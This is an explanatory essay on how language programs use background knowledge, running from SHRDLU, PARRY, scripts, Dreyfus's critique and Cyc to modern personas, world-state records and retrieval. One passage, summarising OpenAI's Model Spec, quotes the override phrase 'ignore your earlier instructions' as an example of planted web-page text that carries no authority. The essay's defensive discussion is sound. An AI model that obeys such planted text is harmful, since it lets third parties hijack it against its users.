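*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) gives the example of Sam and Bill, who hoped to take some girls to the movies, "but they didn't have any money." Grammar alone doesn't settle who "they" are. Readers take the word to mean Sam and Bill because they know that whoever invites someone to the movies usually pays. Winograd saw that he couldn't separate knowledge of language from this knowledge of the world, and that he couldn't give a program everything people know. So he chose a microworld, a piece of the world small enough for a program to have the equivalent of knowing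 who pays for the movie. In it, a simulated robot arm moved coloured blocks and pyramids on a table. A person typed commands and questions and watched the results on a television screen.

SHRDLU had four main parts. The first was a *database of facts*, a world state in the sense used earlier. It recorded, for example, that object B1 was a block, was red and supported the pyramid B2. It also recorded events and their causes. The program updated the database whenever the arm moved something.

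A *deductive system* used these facts to make plans and answer questions. Much of its knowledge was stored as procedures. To clear the top of a block, the program checked whether the block supported anything, got rid of whatever it found, and repeated this until nothing was left. Getting rid of an object required another procedure to find an empty space for it. Because each procedure set goals for others, the program could answer "Why did you do that?" by naming the goal one level up. In the published conversation, the user asks why several times in a row, and the program eventually answers, "Because you asked me to."

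The *parser* worked out the grammatical structure of a sentence by looking for units that contribute to its meaning, such as "a big red block", which Winograd calls a noun group. A set of *meaning routines* then turned each unit into a small program. The program for "a red cube which supports a pyramid" would find a block, check that it was red and had equal sides, find a pyramid, and check that the block supported it. If any check failed, the program backed up and tried another object. The routines also rejected some combinations of words. Picking something up requires an animate subject, so SHRDLU answered no when the user asked whether the table could pick up blocks. The routines could also choose between senses of a word such as "contain", which means having a cube inside when the subject is a box and having it as a part when the subject is a stack.

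### How the scene settled a sentence

These parts worked at the same time, so the rest of the program could reject the parser's reading of a sentence before the parser had finished it. This matters for a command such as "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box," which grammatically can mean two things. Either the blue pyramid is on a block and the arm should put it in the box, or the block is in the box and the arm should put the pyramid on it.

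The parser first tried "the blue pyramid on the block" as a noun group. Since the phrase begins with "the", the person presumably had a particular object in mind, so a meaning routine immediately searched the database for a blue pyramid standing on a block. It found none, so the parser backed up and tried the shorter noun group "the blue pyramid", which matched an object. The parser then read "on the block in the box" as a single phrase describing where the pyramid should go. The arm moved the pyramid and the program replied "OK."

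If the blue pyramid had been on a block when the user typed the command, the program's first attempt would have found it, and the same words could have led the program to put it in the box. Winograd's program interpreted the sentence using general rules of grammar and what was on the table, rather than a rule written specifically for it, as Weizenbaum's program did for "maybe".

The scene gives the rejected reading a probability of zero. The groundskeeper example showed the danger of doing this, but it is safe here because the simulated world consists only of what the program has recorded about it. If the database contains no blue pyramid on a block, there isn't one, whereas a database describing a real table could be wrong.

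At other times, several objects in the scene fit the user's words. Early in the conversation, the user types "grasp the pyramid" when there are three on the table. The program again looks for one particular object, finds three, and replies that it doesn't understand which pyramid the user means. A few lines later the user asks what is in the box, and the answer mentions the blue pyramid. When the user then asks, "What is the pyramid supported by?", SHRDLU answers "The box." There are still three pyramids on the table, but SHRDLU keeps track of when each object last came up, so it takes "the pyramid" to mean the blue one.

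SHRDLU also asked for help with ambiguous words. It handled a command to put a pyramid "on top of" something. But when the user asked how many things were on top of green cubes, it couldn't determine whether to count only the things directly touching the cubes or everything stacked above them, so it offered the user both options. ELIZA's script about the ball had asked similar questions. In both programs, a question to the user was a sign that the background had left something unresolved, whereas DOCTOR's questions gave the user no indication of what the program had understood.

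### What SHRDLU took on trust

A complete record also helps a program decide when to believe what people tell it. SHRDLU accepted statements about ownership. When the user said that the blue pyramid belonged to them, it replied "I understand" and used the information later. But it also caught false claims that DOCTOR would have let pass. When the user claimed that there had been five blocks to the left of the box, SHRDLU checked and replied that there had been only four. When the user asked why it had dropped a certain block, it found no such event in its memory and replied that it couldn't explain a non-existent event.

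The program had much less information about the person than about the blocks. It had a simple rule that people ask questions to find out things they don't know. If one interpretation of a question had an answer the user could already have worked out from their own earlier sentences, the program treated another interpretation as more likely. Winograd regarded this as only a primitive beginning. He describes no way for the program to allow for someone being mistaken about the scene and still identify the object they mean, as Bob does with the man who is really drinking Perrier.

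Winograd illustrated what was missing with the sentence "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." The bottle is more likely to have broken. But if the speaker has just asked where the tool box is, "it" must be the table, because nobody mends a Coke bottle with tools. If the speaker has asked for furniture polish, "it" must be the bottle, since polish would help a table with Coke on it but not a broken one. To tell which is meant, a listener has to work out what the speaker is trying to do. Starting the story with "I just had the craziest dream" would upset all of these expectations.

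Even within the world of blocks, SHRDLU could not always use what it knew. When asked whether a pyramid could support another pyramid, it answered that it didn't know, because there was no example on the table. When told to stack up two pyramids, it tried and failed. The program contained procedures that ruled out such a stack, but the part that answered questions could not inspect them. A user could teach SHRDLU that a "steeple" is a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and it could then build one, but every part of that definition was already in its world. Critics came to doubt that anyone could enlarge such a world into ordinary common sense.

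### PARRY and the listener who expects the worst

ELIZA played a psychiatrist with no past or opinions. Kenneth Colby, a psychoanalyst in Stanford's computer science department, built a program, which became known as PARRY, that played a paranoid patient who had both. *Artificial Paranoia* (1971), by Colby, Weber and Hilf, describes the patient as an unmarried 28-year-old post office clerk who lives alone and bets on horses. After a quarrel with a bookmaker, he came to believe that the Mafia wants to kill him. He is eager to tell this story, but only to someone he can trust.

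Three numbers represent the patient's fear, anger and mistrust, each on a scale from 0 to 20. A threat raises fear and an insult raises anger, according to the formula:

new level = old level + rise × (20 − old level)

The rise is a fraction that depends on the provocation. With a fraction of 0.2, a first threat would take fear from 0 to 4, and a second one like it from 4 to 7.2. Mistrust goes up whenever fear or anger does. With every exchange, anger then falls by 1 point, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by 0.05, so an increase of 3 points wears off after three exchanges for anger and ten for fear. Mistrust never falls all the way back, because each provocation also raises its minimum.

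These numbers affect how PARRY interprets the interviewer's words as well as how it answers them. The program takes certain ambiguous words as references to the Mafia only if mistrust is above a certain level. A compliment calms the patient when mistrust is low or moderate but angers him when it is high, as though the interviewer were trying to pacify him. PARRY can therefore interpret the same words differently at different points in one interview, depending on how the interviewer has behaved, which neither ELIZA nor SHRDLU did. It switches to the sinister meaning at a fixed level of mistrust, whereas a listener using Bayes' rule would gradually find that meaning more likely as mistrust grew.

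PARRY also had a different aim from SHRDLU. Winograd wanted his program to find the meaning a person intended, while Colby wanted his to react as a paranoid listener would, which includes hearing threats that nobody made. PARRY may therefore be working correctly when it takes a harmless question as an accusation.

This gave PARRY at least as good an excuse for misunderstanding as the psychiatrist had. The program relied on keywords and had no real parser. Colby and colleagues say that paranoid people tend to react to alarming words regardless of context, so a program that couldn't follow context could still seem paranoid. When PARRY recognised nothing in a sentence, it could go on with its story and seem like a man fixated on one subject. In one interview it complains that the police arrest the wrong people, and the interviewer objects that they sometimes arrest the right ones. PARRY picks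 out only the word "arrest" and replies that the law should get those Italian crooks, which sounds like the answer of a man with a grievance.

### Whether psychiatrists could tell

Unlike Weizenbaum and Winograd, Colby tested his program on experts. In *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (1971), Colby, Hilf and colleagues had eight psychiatrists each interview one real paranoid patient and one version of PARRY by teletype. They did not tell the psychiatrists that either patient might be a program. After each reply, the psychiatrist rated from 0 to 9 how paranoid the reply was and how paranoid the patient seemed overall. In the PARRY interviews, a researcher corrected the psychiatrist's spelling before passing each message on, which removed one likely cause of failure. The team also sent transcripts to 105 other psychiatrists, 33 of whom returned ratings.

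PARRY came in a strong version, with the full set of beliefs about the Mafia, and a weak version that was merely suspicious. Taking both groups of psychiatrists together, the final ratings compared like this:

| Version of PARRY | Program rated more paranoid | Equal ratings | Patient rated more paranoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Weak | 4 | 2 | 18 |

Excluding ties, the psychiatrists rated the program as more paranoid in 15 of 35 comparisons, or 43%. The researchers considered this close enough to an even split to call the simulation a success. But the 43% combines results from two versions of the program, one usually rated too paranoid and the other usually rated not paranoid enough. The table better supports the researchers' claim that changing the program's settings changed how paranoid experts judged it to be.

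The interviewers' comments suggest that PARRY got by partly because they found psychological explanations for its irrelevant replies. When a psychiatrist asked whether the patient had been trying to avoid the underworld, PARRY replied that no one had any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that this didn't follow, but suggested that the patient may have become too defensive to answer directly. He made sense of the reply in much the same way as the patient who hears "Tell me about boats." Such explanations didn't always help the program. Three clinicians who had tried earlier versions diagnosed brain damage, a mistake that Colby and colleagues traced to PARRY's poor understanding of what people said to it.

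In the next and best-known test, reported in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, Colby and Hilf (1972) sent pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists and asked them which patient was the computer. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) were right. Colby and Hilf also asked 100 computer scientists, and 32 of the 67 who replied (48%) were right. (The website History of Information, like many other accounts, gives the 48% to the psychiatrists.) Both results are about what guessing would produce. Colby and Hilf themselves said that PARRY would fail if people who knew both psychiatry and computers did the interviewing. Unlike an interviewer, a reader of transcripts can't ask a follow-up question when an answer seems strange.

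A year later, Colby and Hilf published a much more damaging result in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (1973). They built a version of PARRY that chose its lines at random and ignored everything the interviewer typed, then sent transcripts to 200 psychiatrists. Of the 69 who replied, 34 (49%) correctly picked out the program, again no better than guessing. PARRY's earlier success therefore need not have depended on understanding the questions, since a supply of suspicious remarks was enough to keep psychiatrists from recognising the program.

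Colby and Hilf concluded that asking people to spot the machine is too crude a test. They also had psychiatrists rate transcripts on twelve qualities, which revealed clear differences. PARRY seemed worse than real patients at understanding language, and it seemed angrier, more mistrustful, more bizarre and less deluded. The random version did worse than PARRY on disordered thinking and bizarreness. It also averaged worse on understanding language, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Only 25 psychiatrists rated the random version on that quality, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for PARRY. Still, the study gives little support to the idea that PARRY understood its interviewers, even in the distorted way a paranoid patient might.

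### Schank and Abelson's scripts

Abelson, whose belief structures Weizenbaum had borrowed, also advised Colby's team on its first test. His best-known contribution to the subject came later, in *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977), a book he wrote with the computer scientist Roger Schank. Their *script*, unlike one of ELIZA's, describes the usual course of a familiar kind of event. A restaurant script includes roles such as customer and waiter, objects such as a menu, and a sequence in which the customer sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves.

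A program with the restaurant script can read that John went to a restaurant, ordered soup, paid and left, and conclude that he ate the soup, even though the story leaves that out. If John asks for the check, the script makes the bill a likelier meaning than a bank check or a move in chess. Schank's group at Yale built a program called SAM that used scripts to fill in the missing steps of short stories and answer questions about them.

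Like SHRDLU's database, a script supplies facts that a speaker leaves out. But a script contains only what usually happens, whereas the database recorded what was true on one table, so a program using a script may have to withdraw a conclusion when the story turns out differently. The script also has to include the relevant possibility. If a fire alarm goes off just after John orders soup, and he is next described standing in the street, the program can't use a restaurant script that doesn't mention fires to work out whether he ate the soup or is expected to pay for it.

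## Why could the small worlds not be enlarged into common sense?

Schank had an answer for cases like the fire alarm. Storytellers usually mention anything out of the ordinary, so a program could follow the restaurant script until the story departed from it, and then treat what came next as people coping with the disruption. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied that this relies on the storyteller's common sense in deciding which events are unusual enough to mention. He suggested asking about things no storyteller would bother to mention. When the waitress came to the table, was she wearing clothes? Did she walk forwards or backwards? Did the customer eat with his mouth or his ear? Dreyfus thought that if a program couldn't answer such questions, its correct answers about the soup were tricks or lucky guesses.

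Many researchers had hoped to give a program common sense by describing small worlds like Winograd's blocks one at a time and joining them together. Dreyfus argued that this would fail for three reasons: everyday understanding is not a sum of separate domains; any fact that a programmer writes down needs more background before the program can apply it; and much of that background is skill, which people have without being able to state it as facts. He set out the full argument in a 1979 introduction, reprinted in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), and in the essay *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation* (1981).

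### What it takes to own a box

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at MIT, admitted in 1970 that a microworld was a "fairyland" and that almost every statement about it would be false of the real world. They still wanted a large collection of them. In one of their test cases, a girl called Janet tells another child that the child's ball isn't very good and offers a lollipop for it. Understanding her remark takes some knowledge of bargaining, owning, wanting, pretending and how children value food against toys. Minsky and Papert filled a page with such topics and concluded that the list was large but not endless, because new entries would eventually become harder to find and less necessary.

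Dreyfus saw no reason to expect that small worlds could be enlarged into common sense. He used the example of owning. SHRDLU had accepted a user's claim to own the blue pyramid and could answer questions about it afterwards. As the AI pioneer Herbert Simon pointed out, the program tested for ownership by checking whether an object had the label "owned". A program that knew what owning was might recall how it got the box, or respond differently when someone asked to move a box that wasn't theirs. These abilities require knowledge of things outside SHRDLU's tabletop world, such as shops, receipts and the law.

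Dreyfus thought that what people call "the world of business" or "the world of the theatre" depends on the ordinary world, rather than being one of the parts that make it up. Someone can understand business only by already understanding a good deal about ordinary life, so a program can't come to understand ordinary life by combining knowledge of business with knowledge of theatre. In his example, blocks are part of a children's world and don't form a separate "blocks world".

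By 1973 Minsky and Papert had reported that several people had tried to extend SHRDLU without getting very far. They blamed the complexity of the original program, a different problem from the one Dreyfus described. A cleaner program might have been easier to extend. But nobody produced one that grew into common sense, and in 2007 Dreyfus wrote that the microworlds still had no successful follow-ups.

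### The second kite

Another story comes from Eugene Charniak, one of Minsky's students. It is Jack's birthday, and Janet decides to buy him a kite. Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and "will make you take it back." Readers understand "it" as the new kite, although the last kite mentioned is the one Jack already has.

A programmer could try to supply what readers know by adding a rule that someone who has a thing doesn't want another one like it. The rule is false for cookies, marbles and dollar bills, so the programmer adds exceptions. These have exceptions of their own, because one cookie is plenty if it is three feet across, and a thousand marbles are too many for most children, though not for those who are fanatical about marbles. According to Dreyfus, every rule about everyday life contains an unstated "other things being equal". Spelling out what that covers takes further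 rules, which contain the same condition.

Probabilities help with part of this. A listener who uses Bayes' rule can treat "Jack doesn't want a second kite" as likely instead of certain, and doesn't need a complete list of exceptions. But somebody still has to specify how likely someone is to want a second kite, marble or table-sized cookie, and a programmer working by hand would never finish.

Winograd tried another approach in the 1970s with a programming language called KRL, in which a program would compare what was happening with stored descriptions of typical situations and use the context to determine which details counted. Dreyfus thought this was circular. If a program comes across well-dressed babies and new toys, it may be looking at a birthday party or a beauty contest. To tell which, it has to know which details to compare, but that depends on having already recognised the situation.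 He thought people avoid the circle because they are always in some situation already, as a guest at the party knows where she is and why before anyone says anything.

### Knowledge that people can't state

Dreyfus suggests that most people know Jack would want to return the kite because they imagine themselves in his place and notice how they would feel, not because they have a rule they could quote. He compares this understanding to swimming, which people learn by practising, without storing a description of their muscles. His best example comes from a society studied by the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu, where answering a gift straight away with an identical object is an insult, so the return gift has to be different and has to come later. How much later is a matter of style. Members of the society usually get it right without working it out, and someone with a feel for the custom can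 introduce a new kind of gift that everybody afterwards agrees was perfect.

If the background includes moods, bodies and habits, a database of facts will leave much of it out. Dreyfus noted that Colby differed from other AI researchers in his attitude to moods. Colby's program PARRY used numbers to represent fear, anger and mistrust.

This part of the argument has the least support. People's brains may use something like rules for giving presents even if people can't state them. Dreyfus admitted that he might never be able to prove otherwise, because to name a piece of background that couldn't be written down, he would have to write it down. Papert had complained about this style of reasoning years earlier in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a reply to Dreyfus's first attacks on the field. He objected that Dreyfus treated his own failure to imagine an algorithm as a reason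 to believe that none existed.

### Cutting grass and cutting cake

Understanding the kite story depends on working out what a pronoun refers to, and understanding the remark about the lollipop depends on knowing what Janet is trying to do. John Searle, who taught philosophy at Berkeley with Dreyfus, argued in *Literal meaning* (1978) that even a plain sentence taken literally needs background, because its literal meaning applies only when the listener makes certain assumptions that the sentence doesn't state.

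He later illustrated this with the word "cut". Someone told to cut the grass should not stab it with a knife, and someone told to cut the cake should not run a lawnmower over it. Yet "cut" doesn't seem to have separate dictionary meanings for lawns and cakes, as "pen" does for writing tools and animal enclosures. The difference lies in the practices of keeping a lawn and sharing a cake, which can change while the words stay the same. At a farm that sells strips of turf, "cut the grass" could mean slicing it much as one would slice a cake. Searle also imagined ordering a steak in a restaurant and having it arrive encased in concrete. The customer never said he wanted to be able to eat it, and it would be odd to say he had hinted at it.

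Searle came to call the abilities and assumptions that a sentence relies on in this way the *Background*, with a capital letter. Some philosophers of language reject his conclusion, holding that "cut" has the same meaning in every context and that listeners work out the rest from what they know about lawns. On either account, a program has to get the rest from somewhere. Searle's examples therefore make Bar-Hillel's problem much larger, because choosing between a word's dictionary meanings can be only the start of understanding it.

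### Winograd's change of mind

Winograd came to agree with much of this criticism. In the 1970s he was already calling programs of SHRDLU's generation "brittle", meaning that they handled formal conversation about a narrow subject well but dealt badly with the fragments and metaphors of ordinary speech. He then met Dreyfus and the Chilean philosopher Fernando Flores. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, Winograd and Flores (1986) argued that people understand language against a shared background that they can never state in full.

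In one of the book's examples, a person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is. The person can't see any, asks where it is, and is told that it is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless to someone who is thirsty. A program with an accurate record of the refrigerator's contents could make the same mistake, because the record doesn't include why anyone would ask.

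Winograd stopped trying to build programs that understood language. The essay *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* quotes his later remark that communication succeeds because the listener is really intelligent, and that people have better ways of communicating with a computer, which isn't intelligent. He and Flores worked on software to help people coordinate with each other, leaving the understanding to the users.

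### Cyc

Douglas Lenat drew the opposite conclusion from the same failures. He agreed that programs lacked an enormous amount of knowledge that people take for granted, and decided that somebody should write it down. In 1984 he began the Cyc project at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Texas, to record what he called consensus knowledge. This is the knowledge that readers need before they can use an encyclopedia. Lenat's examples included that George Bush was President of the United States, that he wore underwear, and that when he was in Washington his left foot was in Washington too.

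Lenat's team wrote such statements in a formal language that a program could reason with. They tried to avoid the mistake of the microworlds by using general categories, such as space, time, events and causes, instead of task-specific ones. Lenat warned that task-specific categories work well at first but later leave the programmer "painted into a corner". He expected to need a database ten thousand to a hundred thousand times larger than that of a typical expert system, a program that applied specialists' rules to a single field. The database was also meant to record which simplifications were reasonable in which contexts, and what people of another culture, age group or historical period would not have known.

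In "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it," the word "it" presumably refers to the dog. If Mary smashed it or pressed her nose up against it, "it" would be the window. Lenat thought a program needed facts about dogs, glass and people to interpret such sentences. Dreyfus thought that readers imagine wanting the dog and being unable to get through the glass, and that Lenat had no way to put this into a database.

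Dreyfus also predicted that programs would have trouble finding the right facts. The more facts a program stores, the longer it takes to search them all, whereas people who know someone well tend to think of the relevant facts about that person faster than strangers do. Lenat accepted that searches slow down as a database grows, and planned to add knowledge about which knowledge to use. Dreyfus replied that this would add more material to search and would need its own rules for applying it.

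In 1991 Lenat gave the project a 60% chance of success, which he would judge by whether Cyc became able to learn by reading books and articles instead of having its staff enter everything. He moved the work to a company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s and continued it until his death in 2023, by which time the database had grown to tens of millions of statements. Companies and government agencies used it for specialised jobs, but it never began to learn mainly from reading. Dreyfus had predicted roughly this result, although one project's failure can't show that no list could be long enough or well enough organised.

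### Background that nobody wrote down

Language models learned from text the background knowledge that Cyc was meant to have. If asked Dreyfus's questions about the restaurant, a current model will answer that the waitress was dressed and walked forwards and that the customer ate with his mouth. It will also say which kite Jack would make Janet take back and why a second cookie is usually welcome. It learned the difference between kites and cookies from text written by people who give and return presents and eat cookies, without being given a rule about duplicate presents.

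This supports much of Dreyfus's case. He had argued that common sense doesn't consist of a list of facts and rules, and the programs that finally acquired a broad version of it don't contain such a list. By 1992 he was also welcoming neural networks, which include today's language models, as a more plausible model of human skill than anything based on rules.

But he did not expect them to get this far. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, predicted that neural networks would fail because of a version of the same problem. A network has to apply what it learned from its examples to new cases, and it may treat cases as similar that people would not. The brothers recount what they call a legend about a network that the army trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did very well until someone tried it on new photographs. All the original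 pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus and Dreyfus concluded that a network would have to share the brain's size, structure and socialisation to generalise as people do.

Language models don't share the brain's structure and didn't grow up in a society, but their training text was written by people who did, which seems to have been a good enough substitute for many purposes. Dreyfus had considered a similar human case, that of Madeleine, a woman blind from birth and unable to use her hands to read braille. His opponents cited her because she had learned about the world from books read to her. He answered that she had a body, feelings and a lifetime of talking to people, and that these might be necessary for learning common sense even from books. Language models had none of these and still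 learned a great deal of common sense. One can still doubt that a model knows what wanting a dog is like, but it can usually tell what "it" refers to, which Dreyfus's argument gave little reason to expect.

### Easy questions that models still miss

Dreyfus thought that a program lacking the simple, taken-for-granted responses in some area had no understanding of that area at all. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, some in text and some with images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question.

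The researchers had started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the test probably makes models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general. But a person who knows which way waitresses walk doesn't forget when somebody rewords the question. A present-day model's occasional failures are harder to predict than SHRDLU's, because SHRDLU could deal only with its table and a present-day model has no such clear limit.

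Most of the wrong answers have little to do with missing background, and visual perception accounted for 73% of them. An example in Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, which takes careful looking and hardly any knowledge of the world. Models also have trouble seeing in other recent tests. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 461 of the 2,876 questions (16%) in all three attempts, and counting was the hardest task.

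*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gives Dreyfus a little more support. It sorts 8,573 failures by 24 models on questions about images that people answer by intuition. Misperceiving the picture caused 53% of the failures and errors in abstract reasoning only 5%, but 41% came from failing to infer something the picture didn't directly show, which is much closer to what Dreyfus meant by background. The same results count against the brothers' worry that networks trained on the same examples would each generalise in their own way. Where five or more models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, perhaps because they had learned from much the same material.

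### From adding knowledge to keeping it out

The difficulty in getting a system to interpret words from within a particular background has shifted from supplying knowledge to excluding it. Winograd had to supply every fact about the table, and Lenat's staff spent decades supplying facts about the wider world. A developer who wants the observatory clerk of 1890 now starts with a model trained on text about antibiotics and the moon landings. Cyc's design had a place to record what people of another period did not know, but language models have no such record because their training mixed all periods together.

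Familiar associations can also lead a model to overlook what it is shown. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images* (2026) criticises popular image tests because camels usually appear in deserts and planes in the sky. A model can therefore answer correctly from these associations, without relying on the picture. The same associations would mislead it about a camel in a car park.

Models can set such expectations aside when told exactly what is different. *LUDIUS* (2026) tests models that control a robot in everyday situations with a simulated person. In one version the researchers state the social norms that apply, and they later reversed those norms to see whether the models were following the instructions or just doing what is normal. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had passed under the original norms, it also passed under the reversed ones.

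The researchers could list each norm they wanted to reverse, but nobody could list everything a clerk in 1890 had never heard of. That list would be as hard to finish as Lenat's. A developer can instead write "you know nothing later than 1890", but this is another short rule that takes a great deal of background to apply. To follow it, the model needs knowledge the clerk didn't have about when things were invented and when words such as "computer" changed their meanings.

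## How is background put into a language model's input?

A developer who wants a model to play a clerk at an observatory usually puts instructions such as "you know nothing later than 1890" in the system prompt. Other background may sit next to them, such as a longer description of the clerk, passages from an observatory manual, notes on earlier conversations or a list of who is in the room. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, with the user's latest remark near the end. Methods of supplying this background differ in who writes the text, when software selects it, and whether anything keeps it up to date.

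OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes an input as a list of messages, each labeled with its source: OpenAI, the developer of an application, the user, the model itself, or a tool such as a search engine. The label determines how much authority an instruction has. Search results and quoted documents have none by default, so if a web page contains the sentence "ignore your earlier instructions", the model should treat it as part of the page's content, not as an instruction to follow. Such pages can still supply facts, which make up most background.

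### One question with three backgrounds

Suppose someone types "Is the bridge still out?" to the same model three times, each time with a different background. (The example and the replies are invented.)

The first time, the model has only the question. It will probably take "bridge" to mean something people cross and "out" to mean unusable, since that is the usual sense of the two words together. "Still" implies that the speaker believes the bridge was out before. The question doesn't identify the bridge, so the model's best response is to ask which one the speaker means. Its interpretation may be wrong, because "bridge" can also mean a dental bridge, which can fall out, or a device that joins two networks.

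The second time, the developer has added a persona: "You are Tam, a gruff man who has run the ferry at Alderford for forty years." The model can now identify the bridge without asking, and might reply, "Aye, still out. I'll row you over for a penny." But this answer is made up, and it misleads the customer if the bridge reopened yesterday. The user's "still" suggested that the bridge was out, and the model accepted this, much as Bob accepted that Alice had a sister. A broken bridge also suits a story about a ferryman.

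The third time, software adds a world state:

```
time: Thursday 07:40
bridge: open to walkers since Wednesday, closed to carts
ferry: at this bank, empty
speaker: Mara, with a loaded cart
```

Tam can now say that Mara could walk across but will need the ferry for her cart. The second line of the record supplies the fact the persona lacked. The last line helps Tam interpret "out", since the bridge is out for carts but not for walkers, and Mara presumably wants to know about her cart.

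The meaning of the question depended mostly on the persona. If Tam had been a dentist's receptionist, the same question would have been about false teeth. But a persona contains little information about what is true this morning, and a model that has to answer anyway will tend to make up something plausible.

The software has to keep the world state up to date. When Tam takes Mara across, it must record that the ferry is now on the other bank, or the next customer will hear that it is still on this side. The software also has to choose which lines of the record to copy into the input, since Tam may not have heard about the repair.

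### A driver who couldn't put a phone in a car

Game developers soon run into the difference between a backstory and an environment. In *Examples of backstory and knowledge base for NPC that follows instructions*, a post on the forum of Convai, which makes software for talking game characters, kaaliya (2023) complained about an NPC (a character that no player controls), a driver called Becky. In her backstory, Becky had fifteen years of experience with sports cars and worked for the owner of two Ferraris, which she parked in the garage in the evening and brought to the office in the morning.

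The user, playing the employer, asked Becky to park the car, and she agreed and asked where. The user then told her to keep a phone in the car. Becky apologised and said she couldn't perform physical actions. kaaliya had expected her to ask which car.

Becky's backstory mentioned two cars, which gave her enough information to ask which one was meant. SHRDLU similarly queried "the pyramid" when there were three on its table. But SHRDLU also had the table itself and an arm that could pick things up, while Becky's backstory didn't say where the cars were now or list anything she could do with a phone. Her refusal was silly for a chauffeur, though it would have been sensible from an AI assistant with no body.

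The missing environment can't be the whole explanation, since Becky had just agreed to park a car. A nurse in the same thread agreed to give a patient paracetamol, said she couldn't when the doctor specified a drip, then complied when the doctor put the whole order into one sentence. Someone answering for Convai blamed the randomness of the model's replies. Randomness is probably part of the cause, but a list of available actions, such as putting an object in either car, would have made the chauffeur's reply much more likely each time.

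### Describing a character

A developer can write a longer description than Becky's, usually called a character sheet, with facts, opinions, habits of speech and some sample lines. In *Beyond Simple Personas*, Pal and Traum (2025) found that the form of the description makes a difference. They used characters that had once talked to museum visitors, namely Sergeant Blackwell, a sarcastic virtual soldier, and Ada and Grace, twin guides at a science museum in Boston.

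The museums' original software picked the most suitable reply from a stock that people had written in advance. Pal and Traum compared it with three ways of giving the same material to the language model GPT-4o. In one, the input began with a summary of the character in ordinary prose. In another, it began with a list of facts in three parts, such as (Blackwell, likes, Johnny Cash). In the third, software looked up the three old questions most similar to the visitor's and put only those, with their answers, into the input. Other AI models then scored the replies. The results for Blackwell were:

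| Method | Tokens in the prompt | Fit with the character's manner (1–5) | Support for the facts stated (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of facts | 2,182 | 3.65 | 0.73 |
| Prose summary | 2,080 | 3.85 | 0.54 |
| Three looked-up answers | 110 | 3.94 | 0.36 |
| Pre-written replies | none | 4.18 | not scored |

The list of facts produced the fewest invented details but the weakest imitation of how Blackwell talks. When a visitor asked whether he liked Thanksgiving, the version with the list referred the visitor to the public affairs officer, one of his typical ways of dodging a question. The version with the summary replied that he thinks about his time in service and the people he has lost, although nobody had written any lost comrades into the character.

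With the twins, the three methods ranked in the same order for factual support, but their scores were closer together (0.87, 0.81 and 0.77). The list showed a weakness when a visitor asked which twin was older. The pre-written answer was a joke that Grace's program had finished twenty minutes before Ada's. The joke was lost when the answers were cut into facts, and the model replied that it didn't have that information. The lookup method retrieved the pre-written answer, so the model replied with the joke.

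The invented claims probably have more than one cause. The lookup method gave the model only three answers to work from, and it produced the longest replies, which had more space for unsupported claims. GPT-4o is also an old model now, so the exact scores matter less than the kinds of mistake.

### Inserting facts when they come up

A character sheet for everything in Tam's village would soon be too long, and most of it would be irrelevant to any one question. Writers of interactive fiction often use keyword entries instead, and some programs call a collection of these a lorebook. The writer attaches the keyword "bridge" to a note about the bridge, and software copies the note into the input whenever that word appears in the latest messages. This keyword matching is as crude as ELIZA's, but it only selects background for the model, which writes the reply.

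It also fails in the same way. The note isn't added for "Can I get across yet?" because the question doesn't contain the word "bridge", but it is added for "Do you play bridge?", which is about the card game.

The lookup method that Pal and Traum used, retrieval-augmented generation, avoids some of this by comparing meanings. A separate model converts each stored passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the user's question in the same way and fetches the closest passages. "Can I get across yet?" should now bring up the note about the bridge. Retrieval is also quick, because the model has less text to process. For Blackwell, replies began after 0.38 seconds with retrieval, compared with well over 3 seconds for the summary and the list.

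The search software selects passages before the language model has interpreted the question. If the question is ambiguous and the search favours the wrong meaning, the passages it returns will make that meaning look well supported to the model.

### What the characters of Smallville remembered

Retrieval can also give a character a past. The best-known early example is *Generative Agents* (2023), by Park, O'Brien and colleagues, who filled a small simulated town called Smallville with 25 characters run by a language model. Each began with a paragraph of description. From then on, software kept a diary for each character in plain English, recording what it did, saw and heard. When the character had to act or answer, the software scored every diary entry and put the highest-scoring ones into the input:

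score = recency + importance + relevance

*Recency* fell by half a percent for every hour of game time since the character had last recalled the entry. For *importance*, the language model rated each new entry from 1 to 10, with brushing one's teeth at the bottom and a break-up near the top. *Relevance* was the similarity between the embeddings of the entry and the current situation. The software scaled all three scores from 0 to 1 before adding them.

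If Tam kept such a diary, the question about the bridge might produce these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Diary entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flood broke the bridge | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| My sister had her baby last night | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Carpenters carried planks to the river yesterday | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
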